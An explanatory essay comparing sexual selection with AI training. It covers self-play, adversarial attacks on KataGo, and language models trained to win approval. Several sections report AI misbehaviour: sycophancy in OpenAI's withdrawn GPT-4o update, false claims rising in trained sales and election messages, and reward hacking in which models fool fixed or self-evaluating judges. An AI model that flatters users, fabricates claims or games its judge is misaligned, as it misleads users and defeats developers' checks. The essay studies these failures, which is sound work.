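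In *On Computational Models of the Evolution of Music*, Miranda, Kirby and Todd describe Gregory Werner and Peter Todd's simulation of a more complicated display. Each male inherits a tune of 32 notes drawn from 24 pitches. Each female inherits a table of how strongly she expects any given pitch to follow another. She hears a random sample of males and mates with the one whose tune she scores highest. Every female has one offspring per generation, with a mixture of both parents' genes for tunes and expectations. A random third of the population then dies, so neither tunes nor expectations affect survival.

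Werner and Todd tried several scoring rules, and the most interesting results came from females who like surprise. For each step in the tune, the score is the probability of the note the female most expected minus the probability of the note she heard. If, after A, she expects E with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.1, a step to E scores 0 and a step to C scores 0.7.

To succeed under this rule, a male has to create an expectation before he violates it, rather than just sing random notes. Suppose half of the notes make the female expect a particular next note with a probability of 0.8, and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A random tune scores about 0.46 per step on average. A tune that uses only notes from the first half, and never follows them with the expected note, can score about 0.79.

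The songs remained varied and kept changing. According to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, they varied most and changed fastest when females combined inherited preferences with a desire for surprise. They also varied more and changed faster when females chose from a small pool of males, presumably because most females then could not choose the most popular male. These comparisons show which choice rules promote variety, but the females' preferences were the only standard by which the songs could improve.

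Werner and Todd based the first females' expectations on folk tunes, so their model doesn't explain where the expectations came from. Eduardo Miranda later built a model in which five agents imitate each other's tunes but never mate or die. The agents developed a shared repertoire of about eight tunes from scratch, so a common musical tradition can arise without mate choice.

### Pairing neural networks by complementary strengths

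*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) uses a form of mate choice to combine neural networks. Model merging creates a new network by mixing existing networks' parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. The paper's program keeps a collection of networks and repeatedly merges two of them. It cuts both lists of parameters at the same random point and mixes the parts on either side in different proportions. The new network enters the collection if it outperforms the worst one there.

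The program favours a first parent that solves problems few other networks can solve, because all the networks that solve a problem share the credit for it. It then gives each possible partner B an attraction score for the first parent, A. On each problem, the partner earns approximately

(*c*/*z*) × max(*s*_B − *s*_A, 0),

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two networks' scores, *z* is the total score of all networks in the collection and *c* is the credit available. The total over all problems is the attraction score. The table gives an example with three networks and one unit of credit per problem.

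| Network | Problems solved | Shared credit | Attraction score as a partner for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4, 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Network C solves half as many problems as network B but gets three times the attraction score, because it solves two problems that network A cannot. The programmers set attraction by a fixed rule, and the networks do not inherit different preferences, so the Fisher process cannot occur.

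Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Attraction made little difference when the networks started out random, but it improved accuracy throughout the run when the program started with two networks whose strengths clearly complemented each other, one trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9.

They then merged two language models, one specialised in mathematics and the other in tasks such as web shopping. Each method had 1,000 evaluations per run, and the table gives the average scores from three runs.

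| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Full method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Full method without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Full method without the random cut | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

Attraction added less than half a point to the average, though Abrantes and colleagues say it played a "crucial role". The average varied by more than that between runs of the same method, so chance could explain the difference. The merged model was also a compromise, since it lost nearly half of the specialist's score in mathematics.

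Attraction added little computation, because the program had already scored every network on every problem. Ten runs of the digit experiment took about an hour with attraction, the same as with the ordinary genetic algorithm. CMA-ES, an established method that adjusted all 19,210 parameters directly, took about 15 hours to reach similar accuracy from random networks. Evolved preferences like those in Todd and Miller's model could require more computation, because for many generations the population evolves designs that are attractive but perform poorly.

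Merging also stops working if networks become too different. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that networks evolving together will stay compatible, because an incompatible one cannot produce useful offspring. They also propose including compatibility in the attraction score, which might let separate "species" of networks evolve. They have not yet tested either idea.

### When choice produces useful variety

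In these simulations, mate choice was useful when an outside task defined success and the program paired individuals that could do different parts of the task. When the choosers' tastes were the only standard, as in Werner and Todd's model, choice produced only novelty.

A program with an outside task can still fail if it preserves the wrong kind of variety. In the digit experiment, Abrantes and colleagues also tried MAP-Elites, a method that reserves places for networks with different combinations of accuracy on odd and even digits. It kept networks that did badly on both, only because they had a reserved place. The collection kept getting more diverse, but there were still many digits that none of its networks recognised. In the ordinary genetic algorithm, by contrast, recombination helped early on, but the networks soon became so alike that further recombination achieved little. Sharing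 credit worked better than either method because it protected only networks that solved problems few others could.

Human listeners can provide an outside standard for music. In the DarwinTunes experiment, the biologist Armand Leroi and his team let public taste determine which loops of sound reproduced, as he explains in Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. Software discarded the least appealing loops and recombined the most appealing ones. The listeners' taste was not part of the tunes' genome, so this was not a Fisher process either. Within about 3,000 generations, according to The Conversation, the loops had developed pleasing chords and rhythms. Progress then slowed because mutation and recombination spoiled good loops faster than the listeners' choices could improve them.

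## Experiments with learning agents that compete in games

In DarwinTunes, listeners decided which loops of sound reproduced. Engineers can avoid the need for human judges by having programs compete in a game, where the rules determine the winner. In self-play, a learning agent trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. This usually relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The agent plays both sides of a game, and training makes it more likely to repeat the winner's moves and less likely to repeat the loser's. The improved agent then plays itself again, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. TD-Gammon, an early success, learned to play backgammon at a level competitive with human experts.

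Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use a solitary version of Go to explain why an opponent helps an agent keep learning. One player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes each player's good moves obstacles for the other, and people have studied the resulting game for millennia. They use the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for one another, and hope it can replace some of the slow work of designing training tasks by hand.

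Self-play resembles contests between rivals more than mate choice. The opponent determines how hard the task is, and no agent chooses a partner, so no preference can evolve along with the winning trait. The closest biological parallel is Moore and colleagues' model of runaway between rival males, in which each improvement makes the other males more dangerous. A male salmon's hooked jaw may be useful only against other males, and an agent may likewise learn skills that only help it beat its rivals. Self-play improves general ability only if the skills an agent gains also help on tasks without opponents. Win rates in self-play cannot show this, because an agent wins about half its games against an equal whether both are improving or neither is.

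### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each team had one to three members. At every time step, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The agents received no reward for using the objects, but they developed these strategies:

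| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
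| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. But the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers got around the loss of the ramps by standing on a box, grabbing it and moving with it. Agents also exploited small errors in the simulated physics. The reward depended only on who was visible, so training strengthened these tricks just as it strengthened ordinary tool use.

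In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and walled them in with boxes. This strategy worked very well, but the hiders didn't learn to build large forts.

The environment also affected how many stages appeared. With one agent per team, seven boxes of fixed shape and no walls, only two stages appeared. Baker and colleagues conclude that varying the environment at random helps new strategies emerge, but their results suggest that the walls may have mattered more than the variation. All six stages still appeared when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes but kept the random walls. When they removed the walls but varied everything else, four stages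 appeared. Baker and colleagues doubt that their environment would produce more than six stages without changes.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything more general by giving them five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents trained with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, a form of curiosity. All the agents could practise the new tasks except in the counting test, where the researchers froze the network and trained only a small addition that read out its memory.

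| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Find out the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

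The last result is the most damaging because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving their surroundings, but not their skills, which were too entangled with hide-and-seek to separate from it.

The researchers also tested agents from each stage and found that going through more strategies improved some abilities but not others. Sixth-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents at locking a box and returning, so memory or navigation seems to have improved. First-stage agents did very well on the counting task, but later agents had lost the ability. On the building tasks, first-stage agents, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones.

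### Games in which every strategy has a counter

The hide-and-seek agents at least kept finding new strategies. In other games, training can return to old ones. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. The table shows what the player in each row scores against the player in each column:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

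If an agent always plays rock, self-play trains it to play paper. It then learns scissors to beat paper, and rock again to beat scissors. Every new version beats the one before, but after three rounds the agent is no better than it was at the start.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a wide class of two-player games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

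Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 3, 2 and 1. On top of the difference in ratings, the cyclic part gives 3 points to A against B, to B against C and to C against A, and takes 3 points from the other player. The results are then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, counting a draw with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

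The averages put the agents in the order of their ratings. But self-play that starts from A moves to C, which beats A but is the weakest of the three, then to B and back to A. In this example, an agent can beat the current opponent and still be worse overall. If the cyclic part were worth only 1 point, A would beat both of the others and self-play would stay with A.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. A 4-4-2 split beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-0-5, which in turn beats 4-4-2. They also used a related game in which players position servers to attract customers.

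Their preferred method keeps a population of agents. It finds a mixture of them that no agent in the population can beat on average, then trains each agent in the mixture against those it already beats or ties with. Training each agent against those that beat it would make the agents more alike. Rock trained against paper, for example, would become more like scissors. The method did better than self-play and two other population methods in both games.

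Self-play came last in both Blotto and the server game when Balduzzi and colleagues judged it by its final agent alone. When they kept all the agents it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto but still came last in the server game. Much of its disadvantage in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs generally train against a large and varied set of earlier versions, because an agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy may have to relearn how. They suggest that human culture similarly avoids such cycles by preserving old solutions.

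### Do strong players escape the cycles?

Colonel Blotto is an unusually cyclic game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people play for enjoyment have a different structure, which they compare to a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. That variety is greatest at moderate skill and shrinks towards the best play.

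Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, each player identifies itself with a code in its early moves, and both then look up which of them is supposed to win. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, as long as either player can still win after they have exchanged codes. Sensible people don't play Go this way, so the proof provides little evidence about cycles among good players.

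Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random choices. The games showed the expected shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess between people, so the shape does not seem to depend on the use of search programs.

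Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training with populations of different sizes. They started each population with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same players. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best player in almost every case.

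Rock-paper-scissors shows why population size matters. In a population of one rock and one paper, another copy of paper beats rock and ties with paper, for an average score of 0.5, so it can replace rock. Scissors can then replace one of the two copies of paper, and the cycle continues. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, all three average zero against it, and only a player from outside the cycle can do better. Rock-paper-scissors has no such player, but games of skill usually do.

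A varied population can thus turn competition into steady progress at the game itself, at least when a stronger player exists and training can find it. But even the best Connect Four player may be unable to do anything else.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

If cycles shrink near the top, a superhuman program should rarely lose to a poor player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but during a game it could only make legal moves.

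One adversary won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was trained with less than 14% as much computing power. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But the adversaries played Go badly, and won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes that a human player would not make. The results therefore form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

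Self-play may not remove such weaknesses, because a program that trains against strong, sensible play may seldom meet the strange positions an adversary creates, and so may never learn to handle them. An agent that exploits its own errors also learns to correct them, and in idealised versions of self-play, training converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues expect real self-play to remove the errors that are easy to find.

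Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that blocked their original adversary, but a new adversary they trained found a completely different weakness. That weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. It also affected other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help. It therefore seems to be more than an accident of one program's training.

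These results are consistent with the spinning top as a description of strong players' games against each other, because the adversary is a weak player overall. But they show that measuring a program against a range of ordinary opponents can miss its worst failures. Czarnecki and colleagues' search programs would probably not have revealed these failures, since none of them had trained to exploit a particular opponent. Self-play made KataGo strong enough to beat the best human players when they play normally, but it also left blind spots that KataGo's own games did not expose.

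### From simple games to mathematics

The best evidence that game skill can transfer comes from language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A single model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only when the game ended. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, none of which were included in the training.

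For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
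| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains are large for the three base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. The Llama model, which has been trained to follow instructions, gains only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which has been trained to reason, gains 1.4. This pattern suggests that self-play may mainly get a base model to use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step, rather than teach it new ways of reasoning. Other training would already have brought out those abilities in the Llama and DeepSeek models. However, a model that starts with a high score also has less room to improve.

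Liu and colleagues give three arguments that the games themselves teach reasoning. They used another language model to search for patterns of reasoning in the games and in the mathematical solutions. Late in training, the game-playing model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This is consistent with transfer, but it doesn't show that the games caused the mathematical improvement, because checking cases is also common in the human writing that the models first learned from.

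Liu and colleagues also argue that opponents have to improve. Training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play did, which is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters. The win rates they cite are much less informative. The trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5% against the fixed model, while in self-play it stayed between 50% and 53% against a slightly earlier version. They take this to mean that the first model was exploiting its opponent and the second was still learning. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and a self-play agent that had stopped learning would also win about half its games.

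The third argument is that self-play beat imitation. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with self-play on all eight tests, but imitation still produced more than half of the average gain. Much of the improvement therefore did not require the model to compete, although the larger model it imitated may already have been a better reasoner. The Llama model did better with imitation than with self-play on two of the mathematics tests.

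Competition also failed to improve reasoning when training did not account for players' unequal chances. Such differences are common in these games. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the first player has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that game and role. If the first player scores 0.3 on average, a win worth 1 counts as 0.7 above expectation, and a loss worth −1 counts as 1.3 below. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave little more than its moves. Its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the correction it rose to 47%.

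The games provide another reason to be careful with win rates. A model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice, a dice game it had not trained on, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.1% against models trained on the other two games. Varied training had a modest advantage on the reasoning tests, where the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% after training on poker alone and 44.5% after training on all three games.

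The team that developed the method produced all these results, using models with at most 8 billion parameters. Independent replications would be most informative on models that already have extensive training in reasoning, because a large gain there would be hard to explain as the method drawing out abilities that ordinary training had left unused.

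## Evidence from language models that compete for approval

In the text games that Liu and colleagues used for self-play, the rules determined the winner. Sales pitches and advice have no such rules, so developers often rely on a judge, meaning the person, model or scoring rule whose approval earns an output a reward. The language model writes several answers to a request, the judge scores them or picks a favourite, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts.

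This training should make the model more useful if the judge responds to substance, but it may only make the model better at display if the judge responds to length, confidence or flattery. The approval rate can rise in either case, so researchers have to compare it with a measure the judge does not control, such as the accuracy of the answers.

### How a judge resembles a choosy mate

The researchers who ran the relevant experiments were studying AI training, not sexual selection. The comparison with mate choice is therefore an inference from their results and not one of their findings. It takes a different form for each kind of judge:

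- A fixed judge resembles a sensory bias. If a reward model happens to score confident answers highly, training will make the language model sound confident, much as males evolve a colour that females already respond to for other reasons. The judge never changes, so no Fisher process can occur.
- A judge that developers retrain on the outputs it favoured could form a loop like Fisher's. A slight preference for long answers would produce longer answers, and a new judge that learned from these winners might prefer length even more.
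- A test that weak models cannot fake resembles an honest signal. A program that must give correct results on unseen inputs is hard to write without solving the problem, just as a small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one.

The loop between judge and model lacks the genetics of the Fisher process. A chick can inherit its mother's taste together with its father's ornament, whereas a judge and a language model are usually separate programs that affect each other only if a developer trains one on the other's output. Bailey and Moore's crickets, which become choosier after hearing attractive songs, are a closer parallel. A male whose tail is too long also dies younger, which eventually stops tails from evolving to be longer, while a false claim in an advertisement mainly harms the customer. Training therefore penalizes false claims only if somebody checks for them.

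Such a loop might not escalate. Suppose answers are most useful at 0 on some scale of flattery, and the current judge prefers 0.5. A new judge that weighed usefulness against popularity would prefer something in between, so the preferred level should fall with each new judge. A female that weighed her sons' survival against their attractiveness would likewise choose a shorter tail than other females like, but females in Lande's model of Fisher's runaway don't weigh the two. Their preferences change because of a genetic association with an ornament that is spreading. A judge would be in a similar position if it learned only from earlier winners and not also from a measure of usefulness.

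Runaway is like a judge that keeps following a cue beyond the range in which the cue was reliable. Detailed answers may be better than one-line answers, for example, but a judge that has seen only short answers may keep rewarding extra detail after it stops helping. Runaway is less like a model that steers its own training by choosing answers that will change what later judges reward. That would take foresight, and neither sex in a runaway aims at larger ornaments in later generations.

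### Winning over customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between competing versions. One training method taught the models to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught them to predict the audience's reasons.

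Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
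| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. For instance, one pitch written after training praised a watch case's soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where approval rose while false claims became rarer.

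The trade-off was less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures even come from different models. The 14.0% rise is about three extra deceptive pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model.

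El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Approval generally rose by at least as much as before. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections increased again, but false claims in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. We would expect this if training exploits whatever biases a particular audience has.

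Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, so the gain in approval was not specific to GPT-4o-mini. They chose these pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. El and Zou measured approval and harm but not usefulness, so the pitches may also have become clearer or more informative.

### Persuading people with more claims

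In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and reported their opinions before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the average shift in opinion compared with people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

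To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. The researchers also trained models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations. The table compares the effects of these methods with those of two other changes, in percentage points.

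| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Researchers tell a Llama model to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

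Accuracy therefore fell as persuasiveness rose, but inaccuracy itself did not persuade people. Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a by-product of making many claims.

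The most persuasive combinations of model and method made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained about three times as many true claims as average and seven times as many false ones. Making many claims may be persuasive because people treat a ready supply of facts as a sign of knowledge, since someone who knows little about a subject finds it hard to produce them. A language model can easily produce plausible claims, whether or not they are true.

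Persuasion is still a real skill, though it is different from being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

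Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's own tests looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

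This case shows that a model can gain approval in ordinary use while becoming worse in a way its developer cares about. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no experiment that separated the thumbs-up reward from the other changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses the cause more generally by working out conditions under which human preference data bias the reward and shift a model's behaviour.

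### Public rankings and the selection of lucky models

Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

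Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody tries to please the voters. If a company submits 27 equally good versions and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

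*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in evolution. In its model, each individual's visible performance is its inherited genetic value plus random luck. The *K* best performers out of *N* become the parents of the next generation, and their young inherit their genetic values, with small mutations, but not their luck. The strength of selection depends on γ, where *K* = *N*^γ. In a population of 100,000, 316 individuals breed if γ is 0.5, but only about 18 if γ is 0.25.

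Selecting fewer parents speeds up genetic improvement until γ falls to a critical value, which depends on how much luck matters. Below that value, selecting even fewer parents slows improvement. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a breeder has one animal with a genetic value of 10 and 100 animals with a value of 8. Each animal's performance equals its genetic value, except that one time in 50 luck adds 3 points. If the breeder keeps only the top performer, a lucky animal with a value of 8 will outperform the best animal about 85% of the time. If the breeder keeps the top five, the best animal will be left out only about 5% of the time. Very strong selection therefore tends to remove the best genes from later generations.

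Talyigás and colleagues' model fits Singh and colleagues' test of identical entries well, since only luck separated the entries. It fits the training of language models less well, because luck in the model is not heritable. A language model that finds a way to fool its judge will keep using it, so the trick is more like an ornament than like luck.

Singh and colleagues also examined whether models can learn to please Arena voters. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different proportions of data from the site. They then had GPT-4o compare the copies' answers to typical Arena questions with another model's answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as an independent measure.

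| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving the exam score. But the gain on Arena questions may not have been only display, because a model can get better at writing explanations or code without learning more of the facts that a multiple-choice exam covers.

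A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), training on an AI judge's choices gave a very small model a win rate of 83% against its earlier version, while its MMLU score stayed about the same. The trained model had also stopped repeating itself, a real improvement that MMLU doesn't measure.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected that Singh and colleagues' paper undercounted open models and that the numbers behind its claim of a 100-point gain from private testing were unrelated to the Arena. The size of this gain is doubtful, since the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. According to the news site The Decoder, LMArena also argued that testing is good if it helps companies satisfy millions of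 people's preferences. This is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't justify publishing only the highest score. Singh and several of the other researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, though the test with identical models doesn't depend on their neutrality.

### What happens when the judge learns too

A language model can learn to exploit a fixed reward model, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. *CoRe* (2026) traces this finding to work from 2023 and explains that the reward model learned from one range of outputs, while training pushes the language model beyond that range, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

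In *Cooper* (2025), researchers trained a model to solve mathematical problems and scored its answers with a fixed reward model. After about 120 training steps, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%. When they kept updating the reward model during training, the reward stayed around half its maximum and accuracy reached 58%. In *CoRe*, a fixed judge likewise led a video generator to produce broken videos, so the researchers refitted the judge to the generator's latest output.

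In these experiments, retraining the judge prevented exploitation, whereas in a Fisher process a changing preference drives the ornament further. The difference probably depends on what the judge learns from. A judge trained to tell good outputs from bad ones can stop rewarding a trick, but one trained only to favor previous winners will reinforce it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns of the second outcome, in which a judge and model that adapt to each other without an outside standard may settle on the same shortcuts.

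The closest case to a loop between preference and display is a self-rewarding model, which judges its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give it. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. A simple update squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Over three rounds, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. This improves the model if the first answer is right and entrenches an error if it is wrong, just as Lande's runaway can make tails longer or shorter depending on how it starts.

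Experiments with self-evaluation and joint training show why an outside standard matters:

- In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained for a long time with self-evaluation learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.
- *V_1* (2026) trains a model to write solutions and check them at the same time. Without special rules, the checker gives every solution a middling score, or the writer may produce empty solutions that are easy to judge. The researchers avoided this partly by rewarding the writer only for code that passed every test.

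The empty solutions resemble a Fisher process in one respect, since writer and checker succeed together without doing anything useful. But neither experiment shows a preference and a display growing stronger together. Researchers design joint training to prevent exploitation, so these studies are not a fair test of how often a Fisher-like loop would arise if nobody tried to stop it.

Another way to protect a weak judge is to give the model an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this by having two copies of a model argue before a weaker judge that does not learn. It measures exploitation by how much the judge's accuracy falls during training, and reports that debate reduced exploitation. This suggests that competition can work against deceptive display if rivals gain by exposing it.

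### Tests that models can and cannot fake

A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming. In *Cooper*, a simple rule that checked the answers led to steady improvement, without the collapse that the fixed reward model caused. Charm and confidence do not raise the score under such a rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a rule for part of the reward because its AI judge gave higher scores to outputs that contained self-praise.

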